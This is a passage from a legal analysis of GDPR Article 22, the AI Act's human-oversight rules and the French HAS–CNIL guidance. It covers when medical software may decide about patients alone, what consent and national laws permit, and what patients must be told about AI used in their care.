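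The case gives hospitals limited guidance because nobody at Uber looked at the blocks, so the authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. Taken literally, Verdier's wording requires less than the 2018 guidelines and the authority's own 2025 draft do. A dispute about Uber's present system, in which employees review suspensions, would be far more useful to a radiology department. The case also took six years from complaint to fine.

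### The record in health care

The best-known Article 22 cases concern credit checks and delivery riders, not patients. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring, a German court's order of November 2025 that SCHUFA explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. Lazcoz and de Hert mention a €2.6 million fine that the Italian authority imposed in June 2021 on Foodinho, a food delivery platform. Foodinho used algorithms to manage its riders and relied on the contract exception, but had not taken the protective measures that paragraph 3 requires.

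None of these is a sanction against a hospital, a doctor or a maker of medical software. The list is incomplete, so it may omit a smaller medical case. But the fines in Friuli were based on other articles, and there is no prominent medical case like the Uber decision.

There are plausible reasons for this. A hospital can nearly always point to a doctor's signature, and an authority would have to show that the doctor signed without meaningfully reviewing the decision. It is much easier to show that a hospital had no legal basis for a risk list or never carried out an impact assessment. Patients are also badly placed to complain. Uber drivers noticed at once that their accounts were blocked, and 171 of them could compare experiences, but a patient whose X-ray nobody looked at receives the same letter as everyone else. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two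 in five residents were also unaware of their right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

People often confuse Article 22 of the GDPR with the AI Act's separate requirement for human oversight. Renner and colleagues distinguish the two by their purpose. Article 22 restricts automated decisions to protect the rights of the person concerned, while human oversight protects the quality and safety of the system's use.

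Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to the makers of high-risk systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The deployer, a person or body that uses the system professionally, such as a hospital, has duties under other articles. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

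Unlike Article 22, Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. The maker must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human decision. This requirement is sensible but modest, since experiments on automation bias suggest that a radiologist who knows people trust software too much may still overlook a tumour that the software missed. The maker does not have to show that overseers catch a certain share of errors.

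Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act overlap only in part. When a radiologist reads every image with the help of high-risk software, Article 14 applies but Article 22 does not. If a hospital let software clear normal X-rays on its own, while a trained employee watched the error statistics and could switch it off at any time, the arrangement might satisfy Article 14. But the software would still be making a solely automated decision about each patient whose image nobody saw, and the AI Act does not make that lawful. Article 22 also covers software that is not AI, such as a fixed formula that ranks patients.

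Diagnostic software is generally high-risk under the AI Act if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most such products. The Act separately lists software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Under the 2024 version, Article 14 was to apply to listed uses such as triage from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

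The European Parliament adopted its position on the amendments to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, after negotiators from the EU institutions agreed on a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulations* (2026) records that, six days later, the Council's secretariat asked the member states' representatives to back the same text. Under both the old timetable and the proposed one, manufacturers do not yet have to comply with Article 14 at the end of 2026 merely because their software is a medical device.

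In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a revision of medical device law that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply directly. The Commission could then write similar requirements into medical device law. This change does not appear to have become law. The title of the text that Parliament adopted in June mentions the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery, but not those on medical devices. This suggests that the institutions left the matter to the separate proposal, though it is not conclusive because the annex is part of the AI Act. If the change does go through, Article 22 would stay the same, but the duty to design medical software with automation bias in mind would depend on what the Commission puts in its place.

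### The French guide and its levels of supervision

France has tried to turn these rules into instructions for hospitals and practices. HAS and the CNIL completed a draft guide on 16 February 2026 and took public comments from 5 March to 16 April, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from the legal department of AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals.

A final version has since replaced the draft. According to Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, the guide dates from 18 November and clarifies existing rules without adding any. Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, reports that HAS and the CNIL published it on 27 November as eleven practical sheets, which cover AI systems used in care whether or not they are medical devices. Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, reports that its rules for doctors in private practice include checking that a tool has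 the CE mark, learning to use it and validating each decision they make with its help.

The February draft proposed two levels of supervision. Full supervision means that a human reviews every result the software produces. Renner and colleagues recommended it for decisions with a major impact on care, for example when the result leads to an invasive procedure. They reserved lighter supervision, which concentrates on sensitive cases or known risks, for non-clinical uses. They did not assign either level to clinical uses with a minor impact, such as software that picks the time of a routine blood test. The lighter level was apparently not meant for those uses, because they wrote elsewhere in the draft that the professional in charge must supervise every decision about a patient's care.

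They wrote that there was no standard for carrying out human oversight and that each hospital had to adapt it to the way it organises care. They left open whether the supervisor should belong to the team treating the patient or come from outside, what her specialty should be, when she should step in and what share of cases she should see.

They also wanted hospitals to guarantee the doctor's freedom to disagree with the software. Where necessary, a procedure for disagreements could require her to note in the patient's file that she had departed from the result, and why. Such notes help a hospital find the software's weaknesses. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing is quicker, which matters to a radiologist with 17 seconds per image. Recording the doctor's choice whether or not she follows the software, as they also recommended, would reduce this imbalance if both entries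 took equally long.

The 200 chest X-rays would presumably need full supervision, with the radiologist reviewing every one, because a missed finding can delay treatment of a serious disease. But the supervision level sets only the share of results a human reviews, not how long or how carefully she looks. A hospital that gave her 70 minutes for all 200 could still record a review rate of 100 percent.

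## When a fully automated medical decision is allowed

A hospital that does not want a doctor to review every result can let the software decide under one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The exception for contracts is of little use when the decision rests on health data, so the remaining options are explicit consent and a law that authorises the decision. Mourby (2021), in *‘Leading by Science’ through Covid-19*, identifies the same two options.

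If a private clinic lets software alone decide whether a patient's mole needs removing, it needs the patient's explicit consent, whatever the terms of their contract. Once it has that consent, it doesn't need the contract exception, which matters only for decisions made without health data, such as refusing to let a patient pay in instalments because of her credit record. Even then, the automated decision must be necessary for the contract. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, it is not necessary if the clinic has an effective and less intrusive way of deciding.

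A law that authorises fully automated decisions using health data must serve a substantial public interest and be proportionate to it. The GDPR's preamble refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law, so a hospital's general duty to treat patients probably does not authorise them.

### A procedure for hospitals

A hospital could check a planned use of software in this order:

1. Does the output decide something serious about a particular patient, or do staff draw strongly on it when they decide? If neither is true, Article 22 does not apply.
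2. Does someone with the authority, competence and information to change the result actually consider each case before the result takes effect? If so, Article 22 does not apply.
3. Does the decision use health data? If not, any of the three exceptions will do.
4. If it does, is there an EU or national law that authorises this kind of decision, serves a substantial public interest and sets safeguards? If so, the hospital may go ahead and must follow those safeguards.
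5. If there is no such law, can patients refuse without disadvantage and have a human decide instead? If so, the hospital may ask for their explicit consent, unless national law rules consent out. It must also let them obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result.
6. If neither a law nor consent is available, a human has to take a meaningful part in the decision.

For the emergency department that calls patients in the order its software ranks them, the answers to the first three questions are yes, no and yes. France has no law that would satisfy the fourth step. At the fifth, a man with chest pain is hardly in a position to decide whether software should rank him. A nurse therefore has to review the ranking.

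When a decision passes this test, the hospital also needs a legal basis for using the data and usually an impact assessment, and the software must comply with medical device law.

### Can a sick patient consent freely?

Renner and colleagues distinguish medical consent, which is agreement to an examination or treatment, from consent under the GDPR, which is agreement to a use of personal data. GDPR consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it at any time, without giving reasons and as easily as she gave it. A woman who signs a form for a biopsy has therefore not agreed that software alone may decide whether she needs one.

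The hardest of these conditions to meet in a hospital is that consent must be free. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. Consent is also doubtful under the preamble where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, especially if the controller is a public authority, as many hospitals are. A patient depends on the hospital for her care and may worry that refusing will annoy the people treating her.

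Suppose a hospital offers a patient a result from software today or one from a radiologist in six weeks. If patients already waited six weeks before the hospital bought the software, she loses nothing by refusing it. But if the wait used to be one week and grew because the hospital moved its radiologists to other work, the hospital has made the software harder to refuse. The GDPR does not specify how much longer a patient who refuses may have to wait. A reasonable test would be whether refusing leaves her worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software.

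Withdrawing consent affects only future decisions. If software sends a patient home on Monday and she withdraws her consent on Tuesday, Monday's decision remains lawful, but the hospital may not let software alone make the next one. She can still ask a doctor to look at Monday's result, because paragraph 3 gives her the right to human intervention. Withdrawal is more dangerous when a device is already treating the patient. An insulin pump that stopped when its user withdrew consent could kill her, so the manufacturer has to provide a manual mode and the clinic has to be ready to take over the dosing.

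In practice, the hospital must offer a human alternative from the start, although Article 22 does not say so. A patient who cannot get a decision any other way is not free to refuse, and a patient who contests a result needs somebody to review it. This need not cancel the savings from automation. If 10,000 patients a year are offered an automated result, 10 percent refuse, and 5 percent of the rest ask for a review, doctors have to handle 1,450 cases (1,000 refusals and 450 reviews). But the hospital must keep enough practised doctors to handle these cases well, and the fewer patients refuse, the more tempting it will be to cut those posts.

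Consent also fails when a decision about one patient depends on other people's data. If a patient in the emergency department refuses to let software rank her, a nurse can place her in the queue by hand, but her wait still depends on where the software has put everyone else. Mourby points out that Article 22 does not expressly require the automated processing to use the affected person's own data. Mourby's example is the COVID-19 Data Store, which the UK government announced in March 2020. It pooled data from across the health service, and the published plans included predicting demand, moving equipment and diverting patients to other hospitals. A patient diverted because of a prediction from other people's records would have had no opportunity to consent.

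Such a patient could not make much use of the right to contest the decision either. Mourby calls it "appallingly inappropriate" to explain the logic of the triage to someone who may be dying of COVID-19 and expect them to challenge it. Mourby therefore wants oversight built into the system before any patient arrives, with regulators, experts and patient representatives examining the models.

### Why France bars fully automated care decisions

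Renner and colleagues conclude in the February draft of the HAS–CNIL guide that neither exception is available in French health care, so fully automated decisions about a patient's care are forbidden. They regard consent as generally ill-suited to the use of personal data in care. They add that no French or EU law recognises the use of AI in care as a substantial public interest or expressly authorises automated decisions in care.

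The second step of this reasoning holds under French law. Article 47 of France's data protection act lets public authorities make some administrative decisions by software alone, but not if the processing uses sensitive data, which include health data.

The step about consent is weaker. Renner and colleagues advise hospitals not to ask for specific consent to AI in routine care, because collecting it is complicated and patients and professionals are not on an equal footing. They consider honest information and a right to object sufficient in most situations. This is sensible for decision support, where a doctor decides and the hospital can process the data on other grounds, such as its public-interest mission. It does not settle whether consent can be used for solely automated decisions, where those other grounds are not enough and Article 22 allows consent as an exception. And if consent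 is only "generally" unsuitable, it may be suitable in some cases.

Renner and colleagues also rely on two provisions of the French public health code. The first requires patients to make decisions about their health together with the health professional, and the second forbids doctors from giving up their professional independence in any form. These provisions would make it risky to leave the doctor out even if the patient's consent were valid under the GDPR. However, the first also slightly supports the opposing view, because it treats the patient as a decision-maker and not just the subject of the doctor's decision.

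Taken literally, the ban would seem to cover an insulin pump that sets each dose itself, because Renner and colleagues include carrying out a treatment among their examples of automated decisions. Nobody considers the individual dose before the pump delivers it, though one could argue that the real decision lies with the doctor who prescribes the pump and sets its limits. In radiology, the same argument would let a hospital approve the software once and never look at another image.

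### The case for letting patients choose

The French position can be criticized as paternalistic. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, or agree to a dangerous one while she is in pain and dependent on the surgeon. If illness does not invalidate that consent, it is odd to say that illness invalidates her consent to let well-tested software read her scan. The EU's legislators also included explicit consent as an exception in the same paragraph that protects health data. They can hardly have meant that consent would never be valid in health care, where so many decisions use such data.

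One reply is that a patient consents to surgery only after a surgeon has judged it appropriate. Consent to a solely automated decision removes the professional whose judgement would have protected her. It is also hard for a patient to know how well "validated" software will work for her. Software that misses 1 percent of tumours on average may miss far more in patients unlike those in its tests, and the hospital may not have measured this. The hospital also saves money whenever a patient agrees, which gives it a reason to describe the software favourably.

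These are good reasons to demand honest information and a real alternative, but they don't show consent is always worthless. A man who has used an insulin pump for years knows what it does when he eats or exercises. He can compare it with dosing by hand, and go back to that if his clinic supports him. His consent seems at least as free and well informed as most consent to surgery. The French regulators are probably right about emergencies and waiting lists, but too sweeping about long-term treatment that a patient knows well.

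Consent is least secure as a legal basis for automated decisions where doctors are scarce, which is also where automation might help most. If a patient must choose between an automated reading tonight and no reading for months, she may be wise to choose the software, but her consent is doubtful under the GDPR because the alternative is so bad. A law authorising the automated decision suits this situation better, since a parliament can weigh the benefits and set safeguards without pretending that patients had a free choice.

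### National laws that authorise automated decisions

Renner and colleagues' conclusion covers only French and EU law, and other member states can pass their own laws authorising automated decisions. Germany has one that involves health data, but it concerns payment for care. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer use software alone to decide a claim under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the claim or applies binding fee scales for medical treatment. A private health insurer can therefore let software reimburse a dentist's bill. If an insurer applying the fee scales refuses part of a claim, the customer has the same rights as under paragraph 3 of Article 22.

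The German law allows automation where the customer gets what she asked for or where a fixed tariff leaves little to judge. This approach would be hard to copy for diagnosis, because a normal result is what the patient hopes for but, if wrong, may be the most harmful result she could get. It would work better for access to care. For example, a law could let software approve referrals to specialists but require a doctor for every refusal.

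No EU member state has a well-known law that lets software alone diagnose or treat patients, although there may be one in a narrow field. Renner and colleagues want a democratic and ethical debate before France allows this, and they see large-scale screening as the main opportunity for it.

Mourby describes an argument for using algorithms to ration care. Doctors who must choose between patients do so under great stress and may be biased against older or disabled people. A national model could distribute resources more evenly, and outsiders could check it for bias more easily than they could check a doctor's thinking. Mourby sees promise in this but cites the British school exams of 2020 as a warning. The regulator used a single equation to estimate grades for pupils whose exams had been cancelled. The equation reportedly left out too many relevant factors, and there was a public backlash.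 If a law authorised a bad national model, the model's errors would affect the whole country at once.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have loosened Article 22, though mostly outside medicine. The proposed wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's draft of February 2026, would have replaced the article's opening right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a serious decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three exceptions applies. The proposal would also have let a controller use the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision.

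The first of these changes may have been largely cosmetic, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions and the word "only" would have kept it one. Still, in a doubtful case, a court might be more lenient towards a controller if the text began with what controllers may do. The change to the contract exception was more substantial, because a bank could no longer lose a case simply because a clerk could have assessed the loan. Under the proposed preamble, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but this test compares automated methods only with each other.

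Hospitals would have gained little from the proposal, since a contract alone does not permit a solely automated decision based on health data. The proposal was also carelessly drafted. It merged the first two paragraphs into a new paragraph 1 but left paragraphs 3 and 4 unchanged, although both refer to paragraph 2, which would no longer have existed. Read literally, the condition for health data would not have applied to any decision. A court would presumably have corrected the error, but it worked against the proposal's stated purpose of increasing legal certainty.

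On 11 February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package. The Council's first compromise draft followed nine days later and appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* presents this and other deletions as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities.

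Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft whose preamble restored people's right not to be subject to automated processing, except under certain conditions. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, appears to keep the right in the article itself as well, along with the Commission's looser contract exception. The draft replaces the whole article, so the safeguards and the condition for health data refer to the correct paragraph again, though the condition itself is unchanged.

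The member states' ambassadors agreed on a mandate on 21 October, two weeks after discussing a compromise without adopting it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the last revisions strengthened trade secret protection and added a Commission report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither change concerns automated decisions, so the June wording of Article 22 probably survived, but this is inferred from the reported revisions rather than the mandate's text.

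The Council cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament has a position. By late October Parliament had none, and Rijo found no date for a vote. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its internal negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. In March the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all the pending reform packages before the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely for this one. Until the institutions agree, the present Article 22 continues to apply.

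### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its national law when it left the EU, has loosened the rule much further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. A company or public body may now let software alone make most decisions that seriously affect people. It must tell them about the decision and give them rights much like those in paragraph 3 of the EU's article. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, a standard that comes from guidelines in the EU.

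British hospitals benefit less from this than banks do, because the Act keeps stricter conditions for decisions based even partly on health data. A hospital can meet them by getting the patient's explicit consent. Without consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. These conditions are close to the EU's, so British and EU hospitals still face much the same questions about consent.

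The hospital in Leeds may find it easier to point to a law, however. Mourby wrote in 2021 that the UK's earlier data protection act already let public authorities use solely automated decisions if these were a reasonable way to meet their legal obligations. Mourby thought it debatable but not impossible that the health service could have relied on this for the COVID-19 Data Store. The health service did not try to. In its impact assessment, it answered "No" to the question of whether the processing would lead to solely automated decisions about people, but did not describe who would check the predictions.

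## What patients must be told

No single provision of EU law requires doctors to tell patients about the algorithm for all medical AI, although people commonly believe Article 22 does. Hospitals and doctors instead have four separate duties, which people often treat as one.

Suppose a radiologist uses software to help read a woman's chest X-ray. The hospital must tell her that it is using her data, and why. In France, the radiologist must also make sure she knows about the software. She has to consent to the X-ray, but that consent concerns the examination and its risks. She may have no right to an explanation of how the software reached its result.

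| What the patient receives | Main legal source | Who owes it | When | Which medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about the use of her data | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller | On collecting the data, or usually within a month if they come from elsewhere | Any software that uses her data |
| Notice about AI | National law; AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 50 | The professional in France; the deployer or maker under the AI Act | Varies | AI medical devices in France; triage software and chatbots under the AI Act |
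| Explanation of a result | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15; AI Act, Article 86 | The controller or deployer | In the first notice or on request | Solely automated decisions; uses listed in the AI Act, such as triage |
| Information and consent before treatment | National health law | The doctor | Before the examination or treatment | No special rule for AI |

### Decision support and the duty to explain

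The GDPR's general notice must cover why the data is used, who receives it, how long the hospital keeps it and what rights the patient has. The notice does not have to name the software. If the hospital or the manufacturer later uses the X-ray to improve the software, Renner and colleagues treat that as a separate use that the patient must also be told about. They recommend telling her about such plans when the hospital first collects her data.

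If a hospital makes automated decisions, Articles 13, 14 and 15 also require it to disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for the patient. Articles 13 and 14 require this information in the notice, and Article 15 lets the patient ask for it later. However, all three articles refer to the decisions covered by Article 22. If the radiologist really reads the X-ray herself, the decision is outside Article 22, and the patient has no clear claim to an explanation of the software.

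The articles require the explanation "at least in those cases", which suggests that a controller might sometimes owe it in others. The GDPR's preamble also states that controllers should tell people about profiling and its consequences, and does not limit this to solely automated decisions. But according to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their view and contest the decision. A patient whose doctor uses decision support does not have those rights, so the court's reasoning does little to support her claim to an explanation.

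She can also ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any risk score in her file, though not the method behind it. Or she can argue, citing the SCHUFA judgment, that the radiologist relied so heavily on the software that its output was itself a decision. To make that argument, she would have to know how the radiologist used the software, which the hospital has not told her.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

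The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. It refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the rating. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest of its method, and lost in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had already explained enough.

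CK took the city to court. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that the agency's information had made her credit look very good, although its actual profiling had found her unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

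The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

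An emergency department could probably explain a simple triage score this way. It could tell a patient that the software used his age, pulse, oxygen level and symptoms, and that a lower oxygen level would have moved him up a category. The result of an X-ray analysis is harder to explain this way, because a patient learns nothing from being told which pixels would have had to be darker. The hospital could tell her which disease the software was looking for and show her the area of the image that most influenced the score. But this highlighting only approximates what the model did, and the court asked for an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

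The court also ruled that a controller that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. A country's law may not, as Austria's did, bar access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure applies if an explanation would expose other people's data. This would matter in a hospital, where other patients' scores would be health data.

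The hospital, as controller, has the duty to explain, but the trade secrets usually belong to the manufacturer. A hospital cannot give a judge information it never received, so it has to secure access when it buys the software. Teston reports that the final HAS–CNIL guide advises hospitals to examine a supplier's commitments on access before they buy.

The judgment currently helps few patients because it concerns solely automated decisions, which Renner and colleagues consider unlawful in French health care. On their reading, a French patient would have a right to this explanation mainly when the hospital had already broken the law.

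### What the AI Act adds

Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, two provisions of the AI Act apply even when a nurse takes part in the decision. Article 26(11) requires a deployer to tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them or to help make them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

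However, both articles apply only to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk through medical device law instead and is not on that list. The listed health uses include triage of emergency patients, ranking of emergency calls and public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for health services. A patient could therefore use Article 86 to ask why triage software put him at the back of the queue, but not to ask why diagnostic software missed a tumour on his X-ray.

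It is less clear whether Article 26(11) applies to triage software that is also a medical device. Renner and colleagues describe the article as excluding medical devices, but they also base the duty on the list in the annex, which includes triage. The second description seems closer to the article's text, which contains no exception for devices. The Digital Omnibus would postpone this duty, among others.

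Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. In medicine, it applies mainly to chatbots, whose makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The article does not require a radiologist to mention software that helps her read an image. It also does not generally require a doctor to tell a patient that a language model drafted a letter the doctor signed.

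### Article L4001-3 in France

France filled part of this gap in its 2021 bioethics law, which added Article L4001-3 to the public health code. The article has four clauses, and French Business Law publishes an unofficial English translation of them.

Clause I applies to a health professional who decides to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, if the device's algorithm was trained on massive data. The professional must ensure that the patient knows about the device's use and, where appropriate, is told the resulting interpretation. This covers decision support, so the radiologist has this duty even after reading the X-ray carefully. It does not cover a fixed formula that wasn't trained on data, or a text-drafting tool that is not a medical device. The clause doesn't require the radiologist to explain how the software reached its result.

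Clause II protects the professionals, who must know that the software is in use and have access to the patient's data and the results. Clause III requires designers to make the software's workings understandable to its users. In a hospital, the users are usually clinicians, so a patient cannot rely on this clause to demand an explanation from the manufacturer.

Under Clause IV, the health minister decides by order which devices the article covers and how professionals may use them, after consulting HAS and the CNIL. In February 2026, four and a half years after the law passed, Renner and colleagues wrote that the implementing texts were still being drafted, and urged professionals to act in anticipation of them. They nevertheless list the duty to inform among existing legal obligations. Clause I is already fairly precise about what the professional must do, so a hospital would be unwise to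 wait for the order, though it might argue that the clause cannot apply fully until the minister has defined the devices.

French authorities have described the duty more broadly to the public. In an April leaflet, HAS (2026) tells patients that professionals must inform them when using AI in their care, without mentioning medical devices or massive data. HAS (2025) had described the article more precisely, as a right to information for both patients and professionals when they use such a device.

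The law is vague about when patients must be told. A committee of the National Assembly added a requirement to the bill to inform patients beforehand. In *Amendement no 418*, the deputy Isaac-Sibille (2021) proposed removing it because radiologists, ophthalmologists and laboratory doctors often see patients only after analysing their results, and may decide to use AI during the analysis. Prior notice would then mean an extra appointment before every test, even if nobody ended up using AI. The amendment lapsed, but the adopted law does not include the word "beforehand".

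This practical objection has force against requiring a personal conversation before every test, but much less against requiring a line in the appointment letter. In *Pilotage par les données et l’IA en santé*, Gruson still reads the law as requiring prior notice. Gruson co-founded Ethik-IA, which has campaigned since 2017 for a "human guarantee" in medical AI, and sees the notice as a way to let patients consent freely to care that includes an algorithm. A patient who first hears of the software when she gets her result can hardly give that consent.

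### Italy and California

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, gives patients a right to information about the use of AI technologies in health care. The right is not limited to medical devices or to software that learned from data, but the article does not specify who must inform the patient, when, or in how much detail. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring members of the intellectual professions, including doctors, to tell clients about the AI they use in clear, simple and complete language.

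Article 7 also treats medical AI as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and always leaves the decision to doctors. Italy's law is therefore close to what people commonly think Article 22 says, and it includes the general ban that France rejected.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors to label messages that generative AI has written about a patient's clinical information, and to tell the patient how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption spares patients notices about routine drafting, but, like Article 22, it makes a patient's protection depend on a review she cannot observe. Clause I of the French article avoids this weakness because the professional must inform the patient either way.

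### Three levels of information

Renner and colleagues turned these duties into practical advice in the February draft of the HAS–CNIL guide. They proposed three levels of information, depending on the risk to the patient and whether she can exercise any rights in response.

At the lowest level, the hospital tells all its patients that it may use AI, for instance through a poster, its website or the welcome booklet. It can also publish a list of its systems and their purposes. The next level is for patients whose own care involves AI that helps with screening, diagnosis or medical decisions, or that generates text. Their file or report should at least include a sentence naming the system, its version and the doctor who validated the document. Software that only sharpens a scan usually needs no such sentence.

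At the highest level, patients receive full information before the software is used. Renner and colleagues suggest this where the software poses a specific risk or where the patient could exercise rights in response. Their example is care based mostly on a prediction, with no other clinical data that a human could check.

The levels are sensible in outline, because discussing every piece of software in full would take time from matters that patients care about more. The suggested wording is less good. The model poster tells patients that AI systems may be used to improve their care, which promises a benefit without revealing whether software will affect them. Renner and colleagues also advise hospitals to focus on expected benefits and avoid words that cause anxiety. Elsewhere, they want professionals to learn to discuss the software's limits and uncertainties, which patients also need to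 hear about when deciding whether to rely on a result.

Renner and colleagues advise against asking for separate consent to AI in routine care, where they rely on informing patients and giving them a right to object. This advice does not cover photos, video and voice recordings that identify the patient, for which French civil law requires consent. A hospital may also ask for what they call "ethical consent" when a system carries particular risks, though the law does not require it.

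The position is unchanged in the final guide of November 2026. According to Teston, HAS and the CNIL state no general duty to obtain specific consent for AI, but recommend getting the patient's agreement before recording voice or video or taking photographs. This matters most for tools that write notes from the audio of a consultation. The guide adds no obligations, but Renner and colleagues noted in the draft that their standard recommendations could serve as a reference in audits, hospital certification and lawsuits, so a hospital that ignores them takes some risk.

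The *Rapport sur l'application de l'intelligence artificielle dans les soins de santé* (2024) is a non-binding report from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The organisation's bioethics committee wants patients and doctors to receive information on the logic, significance and consequences of AI recommendations. This is close to the GDPR's wording on automated decisions, but it also covers AI that only supports a decision.

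### How patients react

Khullar, Casalino and colleagues surveyed 926 American adults for *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022). About two thirds said it was very important to be told when AI played a big part in their diagnosis or treatment. Most were also uncomfortable with a diagnosis from software that was right 90 percent of the time but could not give its reasons. The survey predates today's chatbots, and people who say they want to be told may still not read a notice.

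Experiments suggest the notice lowers trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice but attributed it to a doctor, to AI or to a doctor working with AI. Participants who believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. The French model sentence, which includes the system's name and mentions a validating doctor, might therefore make a patient trust a correct report less.

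The same researchers got a similar result with advertisements for invented family doctors, in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People rated the doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when the advertisement mentioned using AI, even just for administrative work. The differences were small, and the participants were judging strangers rather than a doctor they knew.

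These results are a reason to word notices carefully, but a poor reason to withhold them. Patients who trust a doctor more only because they do not know how she works have not really chosen to trust her methods. The experiments also do not show whether the loss of trust is a mistake. Being somewhat more cautious may harm a patient when the software is good, but may help if it leads the patient to ask for a second look at a bad result. The studies measured attitudes to a label and did not test whether patients could tell these situations apart.

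### Can a patient refuse AI?

A patient can refuse an X-ray, but it is much less certain that she can have it without the software. Article L4001-3 gives her a right to know about the software but no right to an alternative.

A patient's best argument against the use of AI in her care is the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR. It applies when a hospital uses data for its public-interest mission or its legitimate interests, the two grounds that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers suitable for AI in care. She has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the hospital must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A general dislike of AI may not be enough. Her objection is stronger if she belongs to a group on which the software performs badly, but she would need to know that, and a standard notice would not include this information.

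How easily the hospital can agree to a patient's refusal depends on the software. A radiologist can hide the marks on an X-ray and read it alone, though this takes longer. Software that builds a scanner's images from raw signals may be impossible to switch off. Renner and colleagues point out that some systems are now indispensable for certain procedures, and they worry that a public list of systems could lead patients to refuse them in advance. They propose training professionals to explain the benefits and the chances a patient might lose by refusing.

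That worry fits badly with their reliance on the right to object. A patient can object in time only if she hears about the software before the hospital uses it, yet for most diagnostic software they would accept a sentence in the report, which she reads afterwards. By then, she can ask whether the radiologist agreed with the software, seek a second opinion or complain to the CNIL. These steps help if she already suspects a mistake. If the report calls her X-ray normal and she feels well, a line naming the software and the doctor who validated it gives her no reason to question the result.

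## Screening in which AI alone clears the normal images

The case for letting software issue normal results without a doctor is strongest in screening, where nearly all results are normal. Breast screening finds cancer in roughly five to seven of every 1,000 women who attend. Radiologists, who are in short supply in many countries, therefore spend most of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong.

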